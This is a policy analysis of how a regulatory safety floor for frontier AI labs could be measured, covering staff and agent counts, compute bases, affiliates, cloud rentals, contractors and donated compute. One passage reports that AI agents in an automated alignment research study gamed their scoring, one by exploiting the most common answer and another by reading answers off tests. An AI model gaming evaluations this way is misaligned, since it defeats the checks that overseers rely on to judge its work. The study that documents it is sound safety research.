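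The manual sorts research staff by what they do. Researchers create new knowledge, technicians carry out technical tasks under their direction, and supporting staff include the secretaries and administrators who work directly on research projects. Managers who direct the scientific side of the work count as researchers. The manual excludes cleaners, guards and canteen staff and counts their wages as overheads. Suppose 250 of the example lab's 400 research staff are researchers, and 25 of its 30 safety staff are researchers. Safety then has 10% of the researchers but 7.5% of the whole research staff. A drafter should probably use the wider group, because a lab's engineers can be hard to tell from its researchers.

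Measuring by payroll instead of headcount can give a very different percentage. In the earlier budget example, the lab spent $150 million a quarter on research staff, including $30 million on safety. Safety researchers were 7.5% of the staff but 20% of payroll, so the lab would already meet a 20% floor based on payroll. Each safety researcher would cost $1 million a quarter, about three times as much as a colleague elsewhere in the lab. Gaps that wide may be rare, but a payroll base would reward a lab for hiring one famous safety researcher instead of ten ordinary ones.

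Research hours differ from full-time equivalents mainly because of overtime. If the safety staff log 60 hours a week while everyone else logs 40, safety's share of hours is 10.8%, which gives the lab a reason to encourage inflated timesheets. The manual removes that reason by capping each person at one full-time equivalent, so full-time equivalents are the best of the four measures for counting people.

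### Published counts of safety staff

Few public figures on safety staff exist, and the best known are about OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined the company's Superalignment team, wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that its scalable alignment team had about seven people. Superalignment had about 25 members left when OpenAI disbanded it a year later, according to Kahn. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told Goldman for the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence there and that only about 16 remained.

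The first two figures cover single teams, while Kokotajlo's covers everyone he thought was working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. None of them includes the staff who worked on misuse or on the everyday safety of ChatGPT, although OpenAI would presumably have counted many of those people under the broad definition it gave the senators. Kokotajlo's number is also one former employee's count, unsupported by payroll records, so it would be poor evidence in a dispute over whether a company had met a floor, though it is good evidence that the group shrank by nearly half.

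### What Anthropic's agent figures measure

AI agents make the labor base harder to measure because they do work that staff would otherwise do, and there is no agreed way to count them. The Frascati Manual's personnel figures cover only people.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Because new agents start as others finish, the total that ran that month may be far higher. The figure excludes the company's other platforms and doesn't measure how long each agent runs or how hard its job is.

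If 30,000 agents ran around the clock for all of August, they logged about 22 million hours, the same as about 140,000 people working 160 hours each. Anthropic plainly did not get as much research as 140,000 extra people would have produced. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

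The other well-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Mint reported that Anthropic calculated this from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

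By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26% at AL4. The AL4 share was below 1% in February, and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. None of the measured work had reached AL5, as Campbell (2026) also reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

The 26% is a share of work, so it can't be converted into a number of workers. A person still supervises every task in it, and may spend an hour on one and a week on another. The share can also rise without agents replacing anyone. Suppose a lab's staff complete 100 tasks a month, and agents then take on 35 small jobs that were too minor to assign to a person. Agents now lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, and the staff are as busy as before. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog similarly called the fraction of work done by AI a fairly useless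 measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

The index's rise from about 1% to 26% in half a year is a good sign that research at Anthropic is changing fast. But the method is new, and Business Today reports that Anthropic itself cited the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A regulator could use the index to decide when a labor floor needs revising, but it is not suited to be a term in the floor's formula.

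### One project, five units

A small experiment shows how much a count of researchers and AI agents depends on the unit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project from April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model teaches a stronger one and the researcher looks for training methods that let the student outperform its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

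The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the student gets 64.6% after learning from the teacher's answers instead, its PGR is 0.23, and if it gets 79.4%, its PGR is 0.97.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier research and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours between them, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran their own experiments and shared results on a forum. Tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In their report for the think tank IFP, Fist and colleagues cite these scores as performance improvements of 97% and 23%, but both numbers are shares of a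 gap and don't measure the improvement in the student's accuracy.

Suppose the example lab ran the same project once in a quarter and had to add it to a labor base. A full-time employee works about 520 hours a quarter, and the lab's research staff cost $375,000 each on average.

| Unit | Conversion | Full-time people added |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Nine agents at once | 9 |
| Running hours | 800 ÷ 520 | 1.5 |
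| Tokens | Anthropic's summary gives no token count | Unknown |
| Compute, using the project's cost | $18,000 ÷ $375,000 | 0.05 |
| Human hours replaced | Depends on how long people would have needed | 0.2 to 8, or more |

The count of instances is nearly 190 times the figure based on cost. The range for human hours is so wide because the two people never reached 0.97, and they might not have reached it even with more time. If the agents replaced only the seven eight-hour days that each person worked, they saved 112 hours, or 0.2 of a person for the quarter. If the two people would have needed a year to reach 0.97, the agents replaced eight people for the quarter.

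Instances are the easiest unit to count but the worst measure of work, because nine agents with similar ideas are closer to one researcher with nine computers than to a team of nine. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents didn't receive different starting points. They soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although their score was still almost three times the human one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as filtering the data or combining several models, and found that agents without direction quickly crowded into a few families.

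Running hours have a similar problem, because a fast model may do in ten minutes what a slow one does in an hour. They also don't compare well with human hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, more than four times a normal full-time job, but under the manual's limit it would count as one person.

Tokens measure how much text a model reads and writes. A small model that produces long, unfocused output can use more tokens than a large model that reasons briefly and well. A token count would also leave out the training runs that an agent starts, whose cost was part of the $18,000.

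Compute covers both the tokens and the training runs. It is counted the same way whether a person or an agent starts a job, and a lab can't raise its total by splitting one agent into ten. But it measures what the agents use, and is a poor measure of what their work is worth. By cost, the April project counts as a twentieth of an employee, which seems low for a result that two people didn't reach in a week.

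Human hours replaced would be the best unit in principle, because it measures labor. But it requires an estimate of how long people would have taken, which gets harder to make as agents take on work that people would never have attempted. The agents also had some advantage in the April comparison, because Wen and colleagues gave them the code for the human baseline, so they could build on what the two researchers had done. One of the agents' better ideas produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training systems. The hours the project saved therefore depend on whether the goal was a high score on two small models or a method that Anthropic could use.

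Experts disagree just as much about the value of the extra labor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim that staff productivity would have to rise about ten times more than it had observed before overall AI progress doubled. Given the fourfold gain in the title, that means about 40-fold. The author, who works for an AI safety research nonprofit, guesses that having staff work about five times as fast would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. Different meanings of "productivity" may explain part of the gap. Still, a regulator setting an official exchange rate between agents and people would have to choose among estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

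Better evidence may exist inside the labs, but outsiders can't use much of it yet. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to say exactly how much.

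### Adding agents to the example lab's staff

Suppose the example lab runs 4,000 agents on average during the quarter, 100 of them on safety. If each agent counts as *w* of a person, the safety share of labor is:

(30 + 100*w*) ÷ (400 + 4,000*w*)

The lab then starts another 1,000 safety agents, which run a small, cheap model and do simple jobs such as rereading old test results. The last column shows the share with these agents included.

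| Weight of one agent | Share with 4,000 agents | Share with 1,000 more safety agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.75% | 18.9% |
| 1 (plain count) | 3.0% | 20.9% |

A plain count of researchers and agents lowers the lab's safety share from 7.5% to 3.0%, because only 2.5% of the agents work on safety. Adding the cheap agents then raises the share to 20.9%, which meets a 20% floor without the lab hiring or reassigning anyone. Adding 938 of them would be enough to meet the floor.

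Counting each agent as a tenth of a person keeps the lab below 20%, but the lab could reach 20% by starting another 500 agents. Any fixed weight gives a lab a reason to run the cheapest agents that qualify.

A safety share measured in compute is much harder to inflate this way. If the thousand agents use 1 unit between them, the lab's safety compute rises from 40 units to 41 and its research compute from 550 to 551, so the safety share goes from 7.3% to 7.4%.

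Including agents won't always lower the safety share. In Anthropic's July figures, safety's share of compute was twice as high in AI-driven research as in AI research overall. Some safety problems suit agents well. In a follow-up to the April study, for example, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If more safety work shifts to agents, a floor that counts only people will miss a growing part of it.

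### New titles, split roles and researchers without chips

Labs could get around a floor on people by relabelling, as they could with a floor on compute, and titles are easy to change. The example lab could meet a 20% floor by giving 50 of its engineers the title "safety infrastructure engineer" while they keep maintaining the same training software. It could also move 250 engineers out of the research category, leaving 30 safety staff among 150. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research, and a rule that covered only research would give labs a reason to reclassify researchers as engineers. The Frascati approach of classifying people by what they do is a good start. A drafter could add that the base includes anyone who builds, trains or tests models, or maintains the systems for doing so, whatever the company calls them.

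Split roles are harder to count because they are often genuine. An engineer might work on training stability in the morning and on a tool for safety researchers in the afternoon. If 60 of the lab's other staff each record half their time as safety, the safety count doubles from 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, or 15%. Some of those people really will be doing both jobs.

A lab could count staff who split their time between safety and capability the way Anthropic counted compute. CNA reports that the company counted compute that served both equally as capability work. Under the same rule, a lab would get credit only for staff time spent mainly on safety. This would miss some useful work, but it would stop a lab from filling its quota with people whose jobs hadn't changed. A company could still argue about what "mainly" means, so the drafter should ask for a short description of each split role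 as well as the percentage.

A lab can also move researchers to safety work without giving that work more compute. Suppose it transfers 50 capability researchers but leaves safety compute at 40 units.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 30 | 80 |
| Safety compute per safety researcher | 1.33 units | 0.5 units |
| Other research staff | 370 | 320 |
| Other research compute per person | 1.38 units | 1.59 units |

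The lab meets a 20% floor on staff, and its remaining capability researchers each have more compute than before. Many of the 80 safety researchers will spend their time waiting for experiments to run, a problem that Superalignment's members also complained about. The transfer would still have some value, because some safety work needs little compute, such as planning how a company should respond to an incident. But a floor on staff alone can't ensure that safety researchers have the compute they need.

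### A separate floor for people

The simplest answer is to leave labor out and set the floor as a percentage of research compute, which already includes the compute agents use. This avoids the need for an exchange rate between agents and people, and the agents in the example that use little compute barely affect the floor. The strongest objection is that safety research also needs human judgment, and a company could meet a compute floor without providing it.

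The April study gives some support to both sides. Anthropic suggested that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for an agent's lack of research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. If so, compute could replace even some of the judgment that people supply. Agents also did better when people let them plan their own work than when they were given prescribed steps.

But the agents cheated. On a maths task, one of them noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding task, another ran the code against some tests and read off the answer. People spotted these tricks and disqualified the results. Wen and colleagues also tried limiting how often the agents could submit answers for scoring, but the same kinds of cheating appeared at any practical limit. They expect the main constraint in alignment research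 to shift from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

The problem was also unusually easy to grade, because success was measured by a single number. Most alignment problems are vaguer, as Anthropic acknowledged, and deciding whether an agent has solved one takes more human time. Human time also limits ordinary research. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that Anthropic's offline monitor flags each week for further automated review, about 50 reach a person, Mint reported.

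A compute floor could make this bottleneck worse. To meet a 20% floor on research compute, the example lab needs another 70 units of safety work, which cost $70 million. That would pay for nearly 3,900 projects per quarter like the one in April. If a person needs only a week to check each project, the lab needs about 300 people just to check them, ten times its present safety staff. Larger experiments would use up the compute with fewer projects, but the lab's 30 safety researchers would still struggle to use it well.

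A percentage floor on people also has a serious weakness, because automation shrinks its base. If the lab replaces 250 of its 370 other research staff with agents, its 30 safety researchers become 20% of the total, so it meets the floor without adding any safety work. Its capability research may even be moving faster than before. The Next Web describes three futures that Anthropic set out. In one, humans still choose the direction of research, but a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. That company would need only 20 safety researchers to meet a 20% floor.

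Hiring is also slow because there are few experienced safety researchers, whereas a lab can rent chips within weeks. If every lab had to double its safety staff at once, some would hire researchers away from universities, nonprofits and perhaps the regulator. The total number of people working on safety would then rise by less than the labs' reported increase.

A better way to protect human judgment is to tie the number of people to the safety compute that the floor requires. A rule might require one full-time safety researcher for every 1.5 units of that compute. Under a 20% floor on research compute, the example lab must provide 110 units, so it would need about 73 people. Replacing capability staff with agents wouldn't reduce that number, and starting more safety agents wouldn't count toward it. A lab that chose to do more safety work than the floor requires wouldn't have to hire more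 staff for it.

The figure of 1.5 is a guess, close to the 1.33 units that each of the lab's safety researchers has now. A regulator would have to revise it as tools for checking agents improve, and labs would argue, some perhaps rightly, that it should fall quickly. It's still easier to defend than an exchange rate between people and agents, because a company can measure both of its parts, hours of human work and units of compute.

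## Whose compute and staff count

A rule that ties safety staff to compute, like every base discussed so far, depends on where the company ends, which is often unclear. A lab may rent its chips from a cloud provider, employ some of its researchers through a subsidiary, and pay contractors for data and tests. The drafter has to settle whose chips and people go into the base, partly because a lab can shrink it by moving work to another company.

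### Moving experiments to an affiliate

Suppose the example lab's owner sets up a second company that the rule doesn't cover and moves 150 units of capability experiments there. The same researchers run them on the same chips, and the lab gets the results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 550 | 400 |
| Safety count | 40 | 40 |
| Reported safety share | 7.3% | 10% |
| 20% obligation | 110 | 80 |
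| Shortfall | 70 | 40 |

Using all compute as the base keeps a lab from gaining by relabelling research as customer service, but the lab can still gain by moving experiments outside the lab. The base then drops from 1,000 units to 850, and the obligation from 200 to 170. A floor on staff has the same weakness. If 100 researchers move with the experiments, the lab's 30 safety staff become 10% of its research staff instead of 7.5%. Under the rule of one safety researcher for every 1.5 units of required safety compute, the lab would need about 53 safety researchers instead of 73.

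*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a similar trick. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to cover companies rather than models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer could respond by splitting its spending among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that existing law has ways to deal with this. Courts can hold owners liable for a sham company's debts (veil piercing) or pool related companies' assets in a bankruptcy (substantive consolidation). Labor law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators have tests for common control. They think evasion would be especially obvious in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

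This is more convincing for a threshold than for a percentage floor. To escape a threshold, a large developer has to split into pieces that each fall below it. Under a floor, it gains from moving even one team to an affiliate, and it may have an ordinary business reason to do so. Courts also tend to act long after the event, while a floor applies every quarter. A drafter should therefore write the grouping of affiliates into the rule from the start.

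Giving each affiliate its own floor would require 80 units from the lab and 30 from the second company, which adds up to the original 110. But a group that keeps all its safety researchers in one subsidiary would fail the floor in the others. A single floor on the group's combined compute requires the same total and lets the safety team stay in one place.

### How two existing laws group companies

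The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a short definition of an affiliate that a drafter could copy. It covers anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" a company, directly or through intermediaries. It doesn't specify how large a stake counts as control.

SB 53 uses this definition mainly to decide which developers are large. A frontier developer gets the stricter duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. But a company is a frontier developer only if it trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second company's revenue could help make the example lab "large", but that company would have no duties of its own unless it also trained a frontier model. A drafter who copied both definitions would therefore cover the lab but leave out the 150 units.

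ARI's blueprint has a similar two-part test. A covered developer must have trained or begun training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that ran only small experiments wouldn't meet this test on its own, however many it ran. These definitions are reasonable for choosing which companies to regulate, but a floor also needs to define which compute those companies must count.

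The US research tax credit comes closer. Section 41 of the tax code grants it for certain research spending, and a regulation in *Title 26* treats all members of a controlled group as a single taxpayer. The group adds up its members' figures before it calculates the credit, and every member has to use the same method. For corporations, control generally means owning more than 50%. A floor could copy all of these rules, with every member using the same conversion between chip models.

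The group then has to divide the result among its members. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2005), a set of temporary regulations, covered both the calculation and the division. Because a floor is a duty rather than a benefit like the credit, each member will want the smallest share. If the example group owes 110 units and provides 90, a regulator shouldn't have to work out which subsidiary is 20 units short. The rule can make the parent company responsible for the whole shortfall.

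A company claiming the research tax credit wants its research spending to look large, so tax officials look for spending that doesn't belong in the total. Under a safety floor, the company instead wants its base to look small, so auditors have to look for compute and staff it left out.

### Chips that belong to someone else

Chip ownership is a poor guide to whose compute base the chips belong in. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. If the base covered only the chips a lab owns, the floor would require almost no safety compute from these two labs.

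Counting all of a cloud partner's chips would be just as wrong. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch converts OpenAI's disclosed electrical power to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The world total depends on how long new chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running and OpenAI had about 11% of them; if it takes six months, the figures are about 12 million and 14%.

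OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total compute. Epoch suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers, freely available models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

An outsider watching global chip totals would have little chance of noticing if a lab moved some of its research elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute, or roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents, went to research and development. If OpenAI moved the same proportion of its research as the example lab did, about 27%, that would be some 240,000 H100 equivalents, or about 1.5% of the 16 million in use around the world.

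The best starting rule is that chip time counts for the company whose work runs on it. Section 41 of the *Internal Revenue Code* takes a similar approach, treating money a company pays for the right to use someone else's computers in its research as an in-house expense, like wages and supplies. But the company can't claim those payments to the extent that it, or a member of its group, is paid for the use of substantially identical equipment. A floor needs the same adjustment. If the example lab rents 200 units and sublets 50 to an unrelated company, it should count 150.

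The rule shouldn't change when the cloud partner is also an investor. Microsoft, for example, both invests in OpenAI and partners with it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. If OpenAI runs an experiment on Microsoft's chips, the experiment belongs in OpenAI's base, whether OpenAI pays cash for the chip time or receives it as part of an investment.

### Counting the same chips twice

Some cloud partners also build frontier models, so two companies with safety floors could count the same chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed in 2026 to rent its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the data center has about 300,000 H100 equivalents and that the price is up to $15 billion a year, which also covers part of a second site. If both companies counted Colossus 1, each would have a larger safety obligation.

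Suppose the example lab rents all its 1,000 units from a cloud company that uses another 500 units for its own models. Under a floor of 20% of all compute, the lab should owe 200 units and the cloud company 100. But if the cloud company has to count every chip it owns, its base is 1,500 units and it owes 300. Together the two companies then owe 500 units, a third of the compute they use. The cloud company would have to take its 300 units from the 500 it uses for its own models.

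The opposite mistake, leaving the 1,000 units out of both bases, is worse for safety. It happens if the lab may leave out chips it doesn't own and the cloud company may leave out chips it rents to others. A rule based on use avoids both mistakes, and the cloud company's records can help show whose jobs ran on the chips.

This rule is harder to apply when a cloud company sells access to a lab's models, as Amazon does with Claude. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and didn't pay for the compute. Epoch follows each company's accounting and estimates that this choice could change the compute totals by about 10 to 25%.

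A floor based on the accounts would treat nearly identical services differently. If a cloud partner provides 100 of the 350 units of compute that serve the example lab's paying customers, a base of all compute would be 1,000 units under Anthropic's arrangement and 900 under OpenAI's former one. A 20% floor would then require 200 units of safety work or 180, so the lab could reduce its obligation by 20 units by rewriting a contract. The contract would make no difference if the base were research compute, which excludes serving customers.

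For a base of all compute, a sensible rule would count the compute a partner uses to serve a lab's models toward the lab's total if the lab earns more when customers use the service more. Anthropic's arrangement would count, but OpenAI's with Microsoft would not, because since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. The drawback is that a lab may not control its partner's chips and would then have to find the matching safety compute elsewhere.

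### A lab inside a larger company

Grouping affiliates can make the base far too large when the parent company has other businesses. Google uses AI chips for search, advertising, translation and maps, and rents many others to cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million H100 equivalents of Google's own chips were running at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, its frontier lab, accounted for about 46% of them, or 1.6 million, including those that served its models to users.

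| Base, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | 20% floor requires |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's estimated compute | 1.58 million | 316,000 |
| All of Google's working AI chips | 3.42 million | 684,000 |

If the floor covered all of Google's chips and DeepMind had to provide the safety work, DeepMind would need to use about 43% of its compute for safety. The figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 62%, because Epoch estimates DeepMind's share of Google's chips at 32% to 67%.

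A very wide base can also make a floor too easy to meet. Safety work can count only if it is in the base, so if the base includes unrelated computing, a company will want credit for any safety work within that computing. For example, a social network might run large models that remove abusive posts or detect fraud. The company could plausibly call this safety work because it protects people, and might then meet the floor without doing anything about the risks of its frontier models.

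The base should exclude a conglomerate's unrelated computing, but this is difficult to separate from the rest. Meta recommends posts and advertisements with large transformers, the same general type of model that powers chatbots. Epoch estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier division, used about half of Meta's own working AI compute at the end of 2025, with a range of 33 to 81%. If the floor were a percentage of the frontier lab's compute, Meta could reduce the base by moving a team that works on better training methods into the advertising business and still let the lab use the team's findings.

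A drafter could define the base by the work done instead of the division that does it. The base would cover compute that any part of the group uses to build, test or run general-purpose models, and any other AI research whose code, data or models the frontier lab then uses. It would exclude ordinary advertising and map services. If the group says a large research team has nothing to do with its frontier models, it should have to show where the team's results went.

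### Who directs, who pays and who gets the results

A definition of affiliates still does not cover research by independent companies. Four obvious tests for whether the lab should count such work often give different answers.

| Work | Does the lab control the company, or share an owner with it? | Does the lab direct the work? | Does the lab pay? | Does the lab get the model or data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
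| The lab's jobs on rented chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments at an affiliate | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Usually |
| Research by an investor with access to the lab's model | No | Perhaps | No | Depends on the deal |
| Custom data from a contractor | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Tests by an independent evaluator | No | No | Sometimes | Only the findings |
| Research in a half-owned joint venture | Perhaps | Jointly | In part | Yes |

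Legal control is the easiest to check, since an auditor can start from the list of shareholders. But a company can get most of what it wants from another without controlling it. According to Epoch AI, Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. Suppose the example lab bought 49% of a data company and became its largest customer. If the test required more than 50% ownership, the data company wouldn't be an affiliate, even if it worked only on the lab's orders.

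A test of who directs the work suits that case better, but a lab can write a vague contract that asks only for "data that improves mathematical reasoning" and leaves the contractor to choose the experiments. It is easier to prove who paid for the work, but payments are also easier to rearrange. For example, an investor could run experiments at its own expense and receive cheaper access to the lab's models in return.

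Who gets the results is probably the most useful of the four tests, because a lab has little reason to arrange outside research that it can't use. The tax rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations* already have separate provisions for research that a company does for someone else, depending on whether the company doing it is entitled to the results. For a floor, the test should cover only results that the lab gets before the public does, or that the public never gets. Otherwise, every lab would have to count all the compute behind published papers and freely available models, because it can use those too.

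The tests work best together. A lab could count an outside company's research if it directs the research, pays for it or gives something in exchange, and if it also gets early or exclusive use of the results. This rule would include the data company's work and the investor's experiments, but not a university project that the lab supports with a grant and learns about when everyone else does.

The compute that contractors use needs its own measure. Section 41 counts contract research as well as in-house research, but generally includes only 65% of what a company pays an outside contractor, which is a simple way to allow for the contractor's overheads and profit. If the example lab paid a contractor $20 million, the same discount would leave $13 million, or 13 units at its usual $1 million a unit. That estimate of compute could be badly wrong, because a contractor that hires doctors to write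 medical questions may use almost no chips, while one that generates data with a model may spend most of its fee on them.

It's better for the contract to require the contractor to report its chip-hours. If the contractor refuses, the drafter can treat the whole fee as compute. The $20 million contract would then add 20 units to the base and 4 to a 20% obligation, so the lab would have a reason to choose contractors that keep records.

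### Contract staff

For people, the best test is who directs the work. If the example lab moves 100 engineers to a staffing agency but they keep the same desks and managers, the lab should still count them as research staff. Otherwise, its reported safety share rises from 7.5% to 10%, just as it did when the researchers moved to an affiliate.

It is harder to decide whether to count data workers, the contractors AI companies use to write sample answers and rate model outputs. Their number can be large compared with a research team. If the example lab used contract workers equal to 2,000 full-time people, counting them would raise its staff to 2,400 and a 20% floor to 480 safety staff. But counting them would also let the lab meet the floor cheaply. With its original 400 staff, it could hire 500 people to label offensive outputs and report that 59% of its workforce did safety work. It would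 be safer to leave this kind of work out of both figures and count only people who design, run or check research.

### Joint ventures

Companies often cooperate on data centers, and counting compute by who uses it usually gives a clear answer in these cases. Amazon's Project Rainier, which supplies Anthropic with data centers, included a campus in Indiana with the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch presumes that Anthropic is the campus's only or main user. Anthropic should count the chip time it uses there, and this would be true even if the two companies owned the buildings jointly.

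Joint research is harder to assign because both partners use the results. Suppose the example lab and another developer each own half of a venture that runs 100 units of capability experiments. If a half share doesn't amount to control, a rule about affiliates might leave out all 100 units. If each partner counts all of them, the venture adds 200 units to their combined bases, though it used only 100.

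When a floor covers both partners, they could split the 100 units however they like, as long as their shares add up to 100. Under the same 20% floor, their combined obligation is 20 units with any split. Until they file an agreed split, each would have to count the full 100, which gives them a good reason to file one. The split matters more if the other partner has no floor, such as a bank. The lab could then assign 90 units to the bank and still get the whole model, so it should count all 100. Section 41's regulations also have a special rule for certain partnerships and joint ventures, so a drafter needn't treat this as unusual.

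### Overseas subsidiaries

If the base includes only compute and staff in one country, a lab can easily shrink it by locating them elsewhere. Chips can be in one country and the people who use them in another, and some groups already spread their research across borders. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. If a US floor counted only research in the United States, Google could leave out much of DeepMind's work.

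The research tax credit excludes work done abroad. This makes sense for a subsidy meant to encourage research at home, but a dangerous model could come from any of a company's offices. A floor should count the whole group's compute, wherever it is.

A government can require its own companies to count their foreign subsidiaries. It has less power over a foreign parent, but it can make the same count a condition of selling in its market. The EU already does something like this. As Kodama and Chen explain, the AI Act's rules for the largest models cover any company that deploys one in the EU, unless the company gets a waiver. Checking a foreign parent's figures would still be difficult if the parent's home government didn't cooperate.

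Two countries could also set floors for the same company. If both require 20% of the example lab's worldwide research compute, the same 110 units of safety work can satisfy both. But if each requires the work to be done on its own territory, the lab must do 220 units, or 40%. Governments could avoid this by accepting safety work done anywhere in the group.

### Paying an affiliate for safety work

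A company can shrink the base by moving capability research elsewhere, and it can make its safety count look larger by buying safety work from an affiliate. US health insurance shows how the second could happen. Under the medical loss ratio, an insurer must generally spend at least 80% of its premiums, after taxes and certain fees, on medical care and improving its quality, or 85% for large employers' plans. An insurer that spends less must rebate the difference.

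The ratio applies to the insurer, but the insurer's parent may also own clinics. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums after taxes and fees and spends $780 million on care, including $200 million at clinics its parent owns. That is $20 million short of 80%. If the clinics raise their prices by 10%, the insurer's spending on care rises to $800 million and it owes no rebate. Patients get the same care, and the parent company keeps the $20 million as clinic profit.

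High payments to affiliated clinics wouldn't prove that an insurer was doing this, because those clinics might treat sicker patients or provide better care. A good study would compare what the same insurer pays affiliated and independent clinics for the same treatment in the same area. It would also check whether the difference was larger for insurers close to the minimum, since an insurer far above it has no rebate to avoid.

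An AI lab could use the same method if its floor were a percentage of spending. The example lab could already inflate its safety budget by booking chips at list price, and by buying compute from an affiliate it could actually pay a higher price. If the affiliate charged twice the usual price for the 40 units of safety compute, safety's share of the research budget would rise from 10% to 14.9%, and the extra $40 million would stay within the group.

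Grouping the companies solves this only if the rule also ignores payments between them. The group should record what the chips cost it, not what one subsidiary charges another. Measuring the floor in chip-hours is simpler still, because the number of chip-hours doesn't depend on the price. The lab could still waste chip-hours on pointless safety experiments, with or without an affiliate.

### Donated compute

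The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet a floor partly by donating compute to outside researchers. These researchers may notice problems that a lab's staff would miss, and they don't need the lab's permission to publish awkward results. Under the consistency rule, a company that counts donated compute as safety compute must also count it in the base.

The example lab needs 70 more units of safety work to meet a 20% floor on research compute if it takes them from capability research. Suppose it donates 70 units to a safety nonprofit.

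| Source of the 70 units | Treatment of the donation | Base | Safety count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | In the base and the count | 550 | 110 | 20% |
| Capability research | In the count only | 480 | 110 | 22.9% |
| Customers | In the base and the count | 620 | 110 | 17.7% |
| Customers | In the count only | 550 | 110 | 20% |

If donated compute counted as safety work but not as part of the base, the lab could comply by donating about 58 units of capability compute, but it would have to give its own safety researchers 70. If it took the compute from customers, it would have to donate 70 units or give its own safety researchers 87.5. A drafter who wants to encourage donations could do so more clearly with an explicit bonus than by leaving donations out of the base.

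Only the donor should count donated compute. This rule is easy to apply when the recipient is a small nonprofit with no floor of its own. But two labs could each donate 70 units to the other's safety team. If each counted both what it gave and what it received, together they would report 280 units of safety compute after using 140. A nonprofit that a lab controls should count as an affiliate, so that the lab can't use it to count the same work twice.

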